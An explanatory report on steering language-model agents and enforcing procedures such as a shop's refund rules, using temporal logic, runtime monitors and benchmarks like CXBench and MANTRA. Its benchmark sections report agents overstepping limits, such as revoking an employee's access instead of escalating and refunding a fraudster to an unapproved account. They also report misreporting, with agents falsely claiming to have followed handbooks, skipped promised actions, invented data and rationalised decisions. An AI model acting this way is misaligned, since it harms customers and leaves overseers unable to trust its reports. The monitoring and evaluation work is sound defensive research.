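# Controlling language models during generation and enforcing multi-step procedures

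## How a model generates text and where control can act

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on a vast body of writing, it can produce answers, computer code or instructions to other software, one small piece at a time. Many organisations now use such models for work that follows a procedure, a set of rules about which steps must happen, in what order and under what conditions. For example, a model that handles refunds for a shop may have to verify the customer's identity before it opens the order. Nothing in the mechanics of text generation guarantees that it will, and mistakes can be costly. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had misstated the airline's bereavement-fare policy. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) cites the case as part of the evidence that generative models behave in ways their designers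 neither want nor know how to rule out. How much anyone can do about this depends on where in the process they can intervene.

### Tokens and the decoding loop

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They come from a fixed vocabulary, which in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4 holds more than 100,000 entries, according to Gim and Zhong (2025), in *Serve Programs, Not Prompts*. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

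p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. Software picks one token from it, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop, called decoding, continues until the software picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

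Suppose that a refund assistant has written "First I will". With made-up numbers, and leaving out the thousands of tokens whose probability is close to zero, the next three turns of the loop might look like this:

| Text so far | Leading candidates | Token picked |
|---|---|---|
| First I will | verify 0.55, refund 0.35, ask 0.10 | verify |
| First I will verify | your 0.80, the 0.20 | your |
| First I will verify your | identity 0.70, order 0.20, address 0.10 | identity |

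The chance of this exact continuation is 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 31%. In roughly one run out of three, the model draws "refund" first instead. After "First I will refund your", the candidates might be "order" at 0.65, "purchase" at 0.34 and "identity" at 0.01. "Identity" drops from the most likely word at the third step to a very unlikely one, even though nothing intervened at that step, because each distribution depends on all the text before it.

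Ordinary decoding never revises earlier tokens, so an unlucky early token stays in the text and affects the rest. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare decoding to a controller that makes one local choice per token and gets no feedback on how the whole text turns out, so early errors compound. The same dependence on earlier text also gives an outsider some control, because changing the text changes the probabilities of everything that comes after it.

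### Layers and activations

To turn text into logits, the network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vectors it received and passes them to the next layer. The vectors passed between layers are the model's hidden activations. They never appear in the output, but after the final layer, the vector at the last position determines the next-token distribution. Amo Alonso and Pavone illustrate this with a flight-booking reply that has reached the fragment "after". At layer 8 the choice of the next token is still generic, and by layer 24 it is almost settled on "noon". Changing the activations partway through the stack therefore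 changes the distribution before the model outputs a token.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers describe functions in the prompt, such as `verify_identity` and `issue_refund`, and the parameters each one takes. The model can then write a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and fills in its parameters. Outside software reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that runs in this kind of loop. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their results and, where available, its messages.

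The model only requests a refund, and other software pays it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says this division holds even for tools that run in the background while the model keeps working: "Your application still executes the tool". Ordinary code can therefore refuse the request before any payment is made. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its programming interfaces, advises developers to check calls at this point, because a model may write a malformed call or invent parameters that the function does not have. Tools that the provider runs on its own servers are an exception, and for these developers have to rely on filters that the provider offers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), for instance, describe lists of allowed and blocked domains for web fetching.

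### Influence and enforcement

Some controls change how likely an outcome is, while others make it impossible. This distinction is important for procedures, which may need a step to be enforced rather than just made more likely. OpenAI's logit bias setting can do both. It adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. According to OpenAI, values between −1 and 1 make the token more or less likely, while −100 should ban it and 100 should force it.

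The difference follows from the softmax formula, in which adding b to a logit multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ. In the example above, "refund" had a probability of 0.35, or odds of 0.54 to 1. A bias of −1 cuts the odds to 0.20 and the probability to about 0.17, so the word still appears in about one run in six. A bias of −100 divides the odds by more than 10⁴³, which in practice eliminates the word. Constrained decoding rules out forbidden tokens directly, by setting their probability to exactly zero so that the output fits a formal pattern.

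Even strong influence over a model can leave a long procedure unreliable. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes all twenty steps of a procedure correctly in only about 82% of runs. Enforcement is also limited, because it holds only for the thing it acts on. If the token "refund" is banned, the model can still write "reimburse" or spell "refund" with smaller tokens. Code that blocks calls to `issue_refund` stops them regardless of the surrounding text.

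### The points along the pipeline

Training sets the probabilities that every run-time method starts from. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training itself as a feedback loop, with human ratings as the signal. Once the model is running, control can act at six points.

| Point | What the control does | Access it needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
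| Before generation | States the rules in the prompt | Text only | Influence |
| At each token | Reweights or masks candidate tokens | The next-token distribution, inside the loop | Influence or enforcement |
| Inside the network | Changes hidden activations | Weights and activations | Influence |
| On text already written | Replaces or inserts text, then lets the model continue | Text only, if the interface accepts edited text | Fixes the edited words, influences the rest |
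| At the tool call | Checks, blocks or redirects the call | Text only | Enforcement for that call |
| After the output is complete | Inspects the answer or the trace | Text only | Can withhold an answer, cannot undo an action |

Text-only access is the narrowest kind. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) defines it as a setting in which users control only the prompt and see only the output text. It is enough for prompting, and prompts can state conditions in plain language. How far prompts can steer a model varies, though. Amo Alonso and Pavone report a test in which a small model, Gemma3-4B, received corrections over five turns to make its writing more or less formal. Barely half of the range of formality was attainable from at least 90% of the starting conversations. This shows that some outputs can be unattainable through further instructions. However, the test covered one small model and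 one stylistic feature, without worked examples in the prompt, so it is weak evidence about whether a larger model will follow a refund policy.

According to a proposition in *AutoCRAT* (2026), a run-time intervention can alter a single run that cannot branch or go back only by changing how the software samples the next token or by changing the condition that stops generation. Temperature (a setting that makes sampling more or less random), logit bias and grammar masks all change how tokens are sampled. Editing text that the model has already written falls outside the proposition because it involves going back, so the table lists it separately.

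The outer control points are the easiest to reach but the last to act. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that control over a model's exchanges with the world should be the last line of defence and not the only one, since the inner loops have already finished by then. This matters less for rules about actions than for rules about words. Blocking a refund wastes some computation and may confuse the customer, but it still stops the money from leaving the account.

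### What users of hosted models can reach

Most users send text to a provider's servers and get text back. The provider keeps the weights, so users cannot change activations. They usually cannot access the next-token distribution either, because sending it to them would be impractical. Gim and Zhong point out that hosted systems keep the decoding loop on the server and expose only a few settings. Sending the full distribution for GPT-4 would take about 200 kilobytes per token, or about 100 megabytes for a 500-token reply. If the user wanted to choose each token, the server would also have to wait for a response 500 times. Gim and Zhong propose that users instead send small programs to the server, where the programs could read and change the distribution.

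Providers return only part of the distribution. OpenAI's documented interface gives log probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists other hosted services with similar options, as well as open-source serving software, such as SGLang, that returns token probabilities to people who run models on their own machines. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable values from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed services it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable. The server has already picked a token when it returns the log probabilities, so they help users measure a model's behaviour but do not let them mask tokens.

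Recent models restrict even this access. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports neither log probabilities nor custom temperature values, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Across the GPT-6 family, developers have to remove both settings whenever the model reasons before answering, and they cannot turn reasoning off on Astra. Anthropic has also restricted some kinds of editing. According to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request fails if the developer writes the opening words of the model's reply or forces it to call a particular tool. With Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic says a request also fails if the developer changes the instructions, the tool list or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced after that point. A developer who planned to add the refund tool to the list only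 after the identity check would get this error. Anthropic is testing a way to add and remove tools during a conversation without editing the original list.

Providers apply some constraints on the user's behalf. OpenAI accepts a schema or grammar that the output must match and a list of tools that the model may call, and Anthropic accepts strict schemas for tool calls. A survey of run-time methods, *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), classifies decoding strategies as black-box controls that work on any hosted model. This is accurate only for patterns that the provider supports, because applying a custom mask requires access to the model's next-token distribution.

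### Why a procedure is harder than a format

A format is comparatively easy to enforce because the output itself contains everything a checker needs. To know whether a closing bracket is legal in structured data, software only has to count the brackets the model has opened in the same output. The legality of a call to `issue_refund` depends on whether a call to `verify_identity` succeeded earlier in the conversation, perhaps dozens of messages before, so the same tokens can be legal in one conversation but not in another.

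*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) examines the simplest token-level control, in which software adds the same set of biases at every step, and notes that it cannot express arbitrary behaviour that depends on the preceding text. A fixed ban on the refund tool, for example, would block the payment before the identity check, as intended, but would also block it afterwards, when the customer is entitled to the money.

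A control that enforces order therefore has to track which steps have happened, using the trace of tool calls and results rather than the model's own account. Suppose the model writes "I have verified your identity" without having made the verification call. The model computes its next distributions from that sentence just as it would from a true one, so a refund may well become more likely. Only the trace shows that no verification took place.

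An obligation is a rule under which one step commits the agent to a later one. If a confirmation email must follow every refund, the agent breaks the rule when the run ends without the email being sent, so no single token or tool call is the violation. Control therefore has to act on the stopping condition, but holding the run open does not by itself make the model send the email. Either the surrounding software must send it, or something must steer the model towards the missing step.

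## Writing the procedure as rules that can be checked

Software can check a rule only if the rule is clearly true or false of a given trace, and companies seldom write their procedures that way. The refund procedure of an online shop will serve as the example from here on. The shop's agent has four tools, `verify_identity`, `open_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_notice`, and must keep five rules:

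- **R1:** Verify the customer's identity before opening an order.
- **R2:** State the refund terms and get a yes from the customer before refunding.
- **R3:** Refund only to the original payment method.
- **R4:** Pay at most one refund per order.
- **R5:** After a refund, send the customer a written notice before the session ends.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses two policies of this kind from τ-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers. One requires the agent to confirm the user's ID before any task, and the other allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. One agent broke the first rule by disclosing order details to a customer it had never identified, even though a second model was checking its output against the policy. In another test, a simulated fraudster asked Claude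 Sonnet 4.5 to send a credit-card refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to do it although its prompt contained the refund rule.

### Temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens and in what order. Computer scientists first used it for programs that may run forever. An agent's session ends, so the right version is the one for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi analysed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

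The logic treats a trace as a row of positions, one per event. At each position some basic statements are true, such as `verified` (an identity check succeeds), `open` (the agent opens an order) or `refund` (the shop pays a refund). The usual connectives combine them: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then). Four operators add time:

| Operator | Name | True at a position when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next position, and φ is true there |
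| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that one, starting now |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later position |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later position |

The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until". F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position.

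Some formulas have a weaker meaning here because the trace is finite. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ recurs forever, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that φ is true at the last position.

The five rules translate as follows, with `agreed` for the customer's yes to the stated terms, `original` for a payment to the original method and `notice` for a sent notice:

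| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| R1 | (¬open U verified) ∨ G ¬open |
| R2 | (¬refund U agreed) ∨ G ¬refund |
| R3 | G (refund → original) |
| R4 | ¬F (refund ∧ X F refund) |
| R5 | G (refund → F notice) |

The first half of R1 forbids opening an order before a successful check. "Until" also requires the check to happen at some point, so on its own this half would reject a session in which the customer only asks about delivery times. The second half allows such sessions. The X in R4 is necessary because "eventually" includes the present. Without the X, the first refund would count as its own repetition, and the formula would forbid all refunds.

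These patterns are older than language models. Business process researchers call R1 a precedence rule and R5 a response rule. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) applies both to a ticket office, where a customer must pay before collecting a ticket and must eventually collect it after paying.

The formulas have no variable for the order number, so if one session covers two orders, R4 forbids the second order's refund and R5 accepts a single notice for both. The simplest remedy is to run a separate copy of each rule for each order and feed it only that order's events.

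### An automaton for R1

De Giacomo and Vardi show that every formula of this logic has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one event at a time. R1 needs three states:

- **Waiting** is the starting state. A successful identity check moves the automaton to Cleared, and opening an order moves it to Broken. Any other event, including a failed check, leaves it in Waiting.
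- **Cleared** is a state that no event can leave.
- **Broken** is also a state that no event can leave.

A trace satisfies R1 if it ends in Waiting or Cleared.

In one example run, the customer first gives the wrong postcode, so the identity check fails and the automaton stays in Waiting. The second check succeeds and moves the automaton to Cleared. It stays there while the agent opens the order, pays the refund and sends the notice, so the run satisfies R1.

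In a bad run, the agent opens the order before verifying the customer, then pays the refund and sends the notice. Opening the order moves the automaton to the Broken state, and verifying the customer afterwards cannot undo that, because the agent has already read the order. This run and a correct one leave the same refund in the shop's accounts, so a test that checks only the accounts would pass both.

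The automaton stores only its current state, so each check takes little computation however long the conversation gets. Automata can also express some patterns that the logic cannot, such as "the trace has an even number of events". De Giacomo and Vardi extend the logic to cover these, but the refund procedure does not need them.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

Software that checks a live session against a rule has to give a verdict before the run ends. Yes or no is too coarse, because a run that violates the rule now may still satisfy it later. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) uses four verdicts, following earlier work by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart: permanent satisfaction, current satisfaction, current violation and permanent violation. The verdict depends on whether the run would satisfy the rule if it stopped now, and on whether any continuation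 could change that.

All four appear in a run in which the agent pays twice for the same order:

| Latest event | R1 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| Identity check succeeds | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| Agent opens the order | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
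| Shop pays a refund | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently violated |
| Shop pays a second refund | Permanently satisfied | Permanently violated | Currently violated |
| Agent sends the notice | Permanently satisfied | Permanently violated | Currently satisfied |

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that one automaton is enough to produce these verdicts. They label each state according to whether a trace may end there and which states the automaton can still reach from it. For R1, Waiting is labeled "currently satisfied" because a trace may end there but the automaton can still reach Broken. Cleared and Broken have the two permanent verdicts.

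R5 never gets a permanent verdict while the session is open, because a missing notice can still arrive, and another refund can then create a new duty. When the session ends, the current verdict becomes final.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

The verdicts matter for enforcement because a guard that can only stop the agent has to do so before a violation becomes permanent. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that such guards can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. His proof covers monitors that watch a program step by step, know nothing about its future, and halt it when it is about to break a policy.

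A monitor watches one run at a time, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can never let a violation pass, even if later steps might repair it. The monitor also has to act at some definite point, so every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

R1 meets them because it forbids opening an order before a successful check, and nothing that happens later can correct the violation. R3 and R4 also meet them, and so does R2 if the software can tell when the customer has agreed.

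R5 does not, because it is an obligation that a later step can still fulfil. Halting the agent after the refund would make the breach final. The monitor could block the refund instead, but then it would also block every run in which the agent was going to send the notice. In Schneider's similar example from electronic commerce, the monitor can forbid a seller to do anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

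A deadline would turn R5 into a safety property. Suppose the agent may take at most three other actions between a refund and its notice. A monitor can enforce this limit by halting the agent before a fourth action. The rule then formally holds, but the customer still has no notice. Halting the agent cannot enforce a deadline in minutes, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. Schneider uses a time limit of this kind to show that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties.

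In an agent loop, the software usually returns an error to the model and lets it try something else. According to Schneider, giving monitors this option as well does not let them enforce any more policies. He also notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces a looser one, but forbids some legitimate runs. An agent that never refunds anyone satisfies R2 to R5, so the number of violations means little unless we also know how many customers were served.

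### Holding back and inserting actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies stronger monitors called edit automata, which can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert one that it did not attempt. To enforce a policy, a monitor must always produce output that obeys it and must leave unchanged any run that already does. If every run is finite, as an agent's session is, edit automata can enforce any policy that a computer can decide and that an empty run satisfies, including R5.

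Their main technique is to have the monitor accept an action without carrying it out, wait until the sequence is valid, and then release everything it has held back. For R5, the monitor would report to the agent that the refund had gone through, wait for the agent to send the notice, and then execute both. If the agent never sent the notice, the refund would not be paid.

This works poorly for a refund. The notice may have to quote a payment reference that does not exist until the bank has paid, and meanwhile the agent may assure the customer that the money is on its way. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a monitor cannot simulate an action that needs an outside system, such as sending an email when the program is waiting for the reply.

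Inserting the notice is more practical. The monitors in the theory respond only to actions the program attempts, so they can't detect that a run is about to end. In an agent loop, however, ordinary software closes the session, so the shop can intercept the closing like any other action. If a notice is missing, the software can remind the model, as the ContrAgent system does in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026). It can instead send a standard notice itself, with the amount and order number from the refund call. Neither option works after a crash unless the shop has stored the pending notice outside the session.

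A monitor cannot insert every missing step. Ligatti and colleagues mention actions that require secret keys the monitor does not hold. An identity check is similar because only the customer can give the answers. For R1, the software can block the order and ask for the check, but it cannot complete the check alone.

### Facts that the trace does not contain

An automaton is only as reliable as the events it reads, and the trace of tool calls is not enough to check three of the five rules.

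To check R3, a program must compare the payment method named in the refund call with the one the customer originally used, which the trace may not show. Kamath and colleagues therefore let their checker query the shop's records. Without such access, a checker can't test the rule. When Xiao and colleagues wrote rules for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they kept the 37 that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and call order. They left out those that depend on the database, so an agent could follow all 37 and still send refunds to the wrong card.

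To check R4, software has to read the order's refund history before the first event, then count refunds in the trace. The rule limits refunds per order, not per session, so an automaton that starts afresh with every conversation would allow a second refund on the same order in a later conversation.

R2 is even harder to check, because no database records whether a customer has understood the terms and agreed to them. A search for the word "yes" would count "Yes, I see, but I'd rather have a replacement" as agreement and miss "go ahead". A second language model would handle both sentences better, but it would sometimes be wrong, and the automaton would use its answers without checking them. The shop can avoid this problem by changing the procedure so that the website displays the terms with a button to accept them. The software can then record the click, which makes `agreed` as reliable as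 `verified`. Giving the model a `record_consent` tool would not help, because the trace would show only that the model called the tool, not that the customer agreed.

### Errors in translation

Even when every fact is available, the formula may not match the policy. It can be too weak, so that violations pass, or too strict, so that legitimate runs fail. The checks that Kamath and colleagues print for their two retail policies include one of each. The first policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but its check accepts only a lookup by email, so it would block a customer who gave a name and postcode. The second policy allows refunds to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but its check accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". That includes someone else's card, unless the refund tool itself verifies the owner.

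Specialists in temporal logic make such mistakes too. De Giacomo and colleagues print the rule that customers must pay before collecting a ticket as (¬get U pay) ∨ ¬F pay. The last "pay" should be "get". As printed, the formula allows a customer to collect a ticket without ever paying.

Another easy mistake is to write R1 as F (verified ∧ F open), which means "at some point the agent verifies the customer and later opens an order". An agent that opens the order, verifies the customer and then opens the order again satisfies this formula but breaks R1.

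The basic statements need as much care as the formulas. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including obscure ones. If the shop's agent can also search orders by surname and read their contents in the results, `open` has to include that search. The shop also has to decide whether a declined payment counts as a refund. If it does, R4 prevents the agent from trying again. Otherwise, a guard that acts before payment should treat each proposed refund as one that will succeed, because the outcome is not yet known.

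*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate procedural manuals into checks. To test the checks, it had the model separately write a description of which actions the manual allows in which situations. A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looked for two kinds of disagreement. A run that passes the checks but violates the description suggests that the checks are too weak. A run that fits the description but fails exactly one check suggests that this check is too strict. In either case the description may be at fault instead, so the model examined each conflict and proposed a repair, for up to five rounds.

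Of the 703 test cases that the system generated across six domains, 285 (about 41%) ended up in the final benchmark. Most of the rest were cases that the system had not managed to reconcile and that nobody reviewed by hand, so they were not necessarily wrong. The low share still suggests that a model's first translation of a manual often needs revision. The researchers inspected all the cases that passed and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both versions, although they removed a few for other faults. The solver searched only runs of up to 16 steps, so it could have missed disagreements that arise later.

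For five rules, a person can do much of this by hand. Schneider recommends running an automaton on sample scenarios. For R1, four short traces can catch many mistakes: one with no events, one that only opens an order, one with a failed check before the order, and one that opens the order both before and after a successful check. Only the empty trace should pass. Xiao and colleagues also translate each formula back into plain language so that a reviewer can compare it with the policy.

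### Rules that conflict

Rules that are each correct can still be impossible to satisfy together. In De Giacomo and colleagues' example of a ticket office, every payment must lead to a ticket, and a customer who cancels may not collect one. Suppose a customer pays, accepts the regulations and then cancels. Neither rule is permanently violated yet, because a ticket would satisfy the first and the second holds as long as none is collected, but nothing that happens next can satisfy both. Separate monitors for each rule don't detect this conflict until the session ends, whereas an automaton built from all the rules together reports a permanent violation as soon as the customer cancels.

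The refund procedure would have the same problem if the shop added a privacy rule against messaging customers who have asked for no further messages. If the request comes before the refund, the combined automaton shows that paying would make a violation inevitable, so the software can hold the payment and pass the case to a person. If the request comes between the refund and the notice, a violation is unavoidable. The shop cannot stop customers from writing at that point, so someone has to decide in advance which rule gives way. De Giacomo and colleagues express such decisions as rules about the verdicts on other rules. For example, a rule can give one rule priority over another in a conflict, or impose a further duty once a rule is permanently violated.

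To find this conflict, a test can search the combined automaton for states in which a customer message is enough to make a violation permanent. Checking only whether some run satisfies all the rules would miss the conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them. Requiring the run to include a refund would still miss it, since the agent can pay, send the notice and only then receive the request. R1 and R4 need three states each and R5 needs two, so the combined automaton has at most 18 states and the search is small. But the maximum multiplies with each added rule, and ten rules of three states each could produce 59,049 states.

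## Measuring how often and how a model breaks the procedure

A shop that has written its rules as automata can run them over recorded sessions and count the violations. It helps to sort them by type as well, because a control that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about another. Five types cover the refund procedure:

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | A required step never happens | The agent pays the refund and closes the session without sending the notice (R5) |
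| Wrong order | The steps happen, but in the wrong sequence | The agent opens the order and then verifies the customer (R1) |
| Wrong content | The step happens when it should, with the wrong details | The agent sends the refund to a different card (R3) |
| Drift | The agent keeps a rule early in the run and breaks it later | The agent gets a yes to the terms before the first refund, but forty messages later refunds a second order without asking (R2) |
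| Rationalisation | The model's reasoning does not reflect what decided its answer | The model writes that it is paying because the customer agreed, but would have paid whatever the customer said |

The types adapt a list in *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026), which draws on studies of models that must follow a protocol. That list has no separate entry for wrong order. It also splits rationalisation into explanations that do not match the model's decision process and explanations that justify an answer the model has already chosen, though an outsider can seldom tell the two apart.

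Software can detect skipped steps, steps out of order and much of the incorrect content by checking the trace against the rules and the shop's records. Detecting drift requires runs long enough to compare early and late behaviour. A trace of tool calls is not enough to detect rationalisation. Testing for it requires changing the supposed reason, for example by replacing the customer's yes with a no, and checking whether the model still pays.

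A model's own report can't replace these checks. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents that work under long company handbooks, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. Many of these statements cited the sections the agent had violated. In one task, GPT-5.5 should have put an employee's departure on hold and escalated it. Instead, it revoked the employee's access, announced the departure to colleagues and then reported that it had completed the required actions.

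### Why the final result is not enough

τ-bench, the customer-service test from which two of the earlier example policies came, compares the database at the end of a run with a target. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), this captures whether the agent "executed the correct sequence of actions". In general it does not, because looking up a record or explaining the terms leaves the database unchanged. For the refund procedure, the final accounts can reveal a refund to the wrong card or a second refund. They can reveal a missing notice only if the shop logs notices there and, as in the bad run for R1, they hide a late identity check.

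A run that reaches the right result but breaks the procedure is a false pass. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that τ-bench itself acknowledged this problem: an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still end in the correct state.

Checking each step in isolation can also miss violations, so the grader needs to evaluate the whole trace. Two refunds for the same order may each look legitimate but together break R4. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still violate the policy, because each check covers only the current state.

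### How often correct results hide violations

CXBench, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, grades the result and the process separately. It has 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The researchers extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts and merged duplicates to get 53 rules, each linked to the evidence that a trace should contain. For example, if a customer reports a banking error orally and the bank requires written confirmation, the agent must tell the customer so and give the address to send it to. The dispute the agent files looks the same whether or not it follows this rule.

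In each run, the agent talks to a customer played by GPT-5.4 mini and drafts the requested action. Once the customer confirms the draft, the surrounding software submits it if the important fields match. Afterwards, one program checks the final business records, and another checks the process, including the order of events and the agent's use of tools. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also compares the conversation with a checklist for the task. Any failed item, however minor, counts as a process failure.

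Seven models attempted every task once, for a total of 840 runs. The result was correct in 582 runs (69.3%), but only 116 (13.8%) also passed the process checks. The other 466 runs with correct results were false passes, which made up 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of those that a check of the result alone would have accepted.

| Model | Correct result | Correct result and process | False pass |
|---|---|---|---|
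| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash score the same on results but differ in process. The sample is too small to rank the models precisely. The 95% interval for GLM-5.1's 21.7% rate runs from 15% to 30%, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons are statistically significant. None of the seven models belongs to the GPT-6 family, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

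The strict grading also affects how serious the failures look. In one insurance run, GPT-5.4 mini prepared a review of a total loss, gave the required notices, corrected the draft and got the customer's confirmation. The submitted review was right, but the agent had never checked whether the person reporting the claim was authorized to do so. The judge also faulted it for not clearly carrying the notices over to the corrected draft. Either fault was enough to fail the run, though an insurer would probably care more about the missing authority check. Some of the rules are also workplace conventions. An insurance rule about the order of two lookups, which agents broke in 47 of the false passes, comes from an institution's workflow, not from a regulation.

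The model judge alone caught 329 of the 466 false passes (71%), code alone caught 38, and both caught the other 99. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the judge. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88.3% of 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini, but a judge that failed every run would have agreed on 77.5%, because the expert failed 93 of them. The judge was more often too lenient than too strict, passing ten runs that the expert failed and failing four that the expert passed. Only one expert graded these runs, and the researchers had also used them to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new runs could be lower. When they replaced the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 of the study's runs, the share passing both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, which shows that the two judges are consistent but doesn't show that they are right.

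Yu and colleagues also tested whether it matters who submits the final action. When GPT-5.4 could submit drafts itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Much of this drop is an artefact, because the scoring still prohibited the agent from submitting anything. When they removed this ban and the related checks on confirmation and matching fields, the share was 18.3%, and the difference from 20.8% could easily be due to chance.

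However, the removed checks include a real rule, that the customer must confirm before the agent submits. With only the ban lifted, 9 of the 120 runs passed, compared with 22 when the confirmation and matching checks were also removed. The sensible reading is that software control guarantees the order it enforces and does little for other duties, such as disclosures. Even this reading is tentative, because the two arrangements have different rates of correct results (64.2% and 67.5%), which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both use the same recorded traces, with no new runs.

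A similar gap appears on τ-bench. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task. Its method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, accepts a success only if the agent also obeys the policy, describes it accurately, reports data as the tools returned it, does what it claims to have done, respects the customer's wishes and answers the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged most of these six conditions from the transcripts.

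The share of reported successes that failed at least one condition ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. In retail, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, putting Kimi ahead.

These figures also count errors other than broken steps. GPT-5 complied with the retail policy in 91% of runs but described it accurately in only 83%. A misquoted delivery time, for example, would count against an agent even though it breaks none of the five refund rules. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. Because they read only flagged runs, this review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

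The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would take an action and then never made the call, which is a skipped step. Mistral's most common error was false data, such as invented flight details or miscalculated refunds.

Scores on τ-bench have risen since then. *τ-knowledge* (2026), from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the older airline, retail and telecom domains. Sierra has added a banking domain in which agents must find their procedures among 698 documents. GPT-5.5, the best model in Sierra's comparison, passed 37.4% of these tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. These scores measure results, so the share of runs that were also free of violations may be lower.

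### Which steps agents miss

MANTRA can grade a trace using checks, without a model judge. To build a test, the system selects related passages from a manual, and a model writes a request and the facts of the case. The model then writes checks that require a particular tool call, forbid one, or require two calls to happen in a particular order. For example, if a monitor is in stock, the agent must not create a purchase order for it. A solver compared the checks with a separate description of each manual.

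Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on each of the 285 tasks. Most were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and an eight-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The researchers then classified all 10,895 failed checks:

| Reason for the failed check | Share |
|---|---|
| A required call never happened | 58% |
| A call that an ordering check depends on never happened | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
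| The calls happened in the wrong order | 2% |
| Every permitted alternative failed | 1% |

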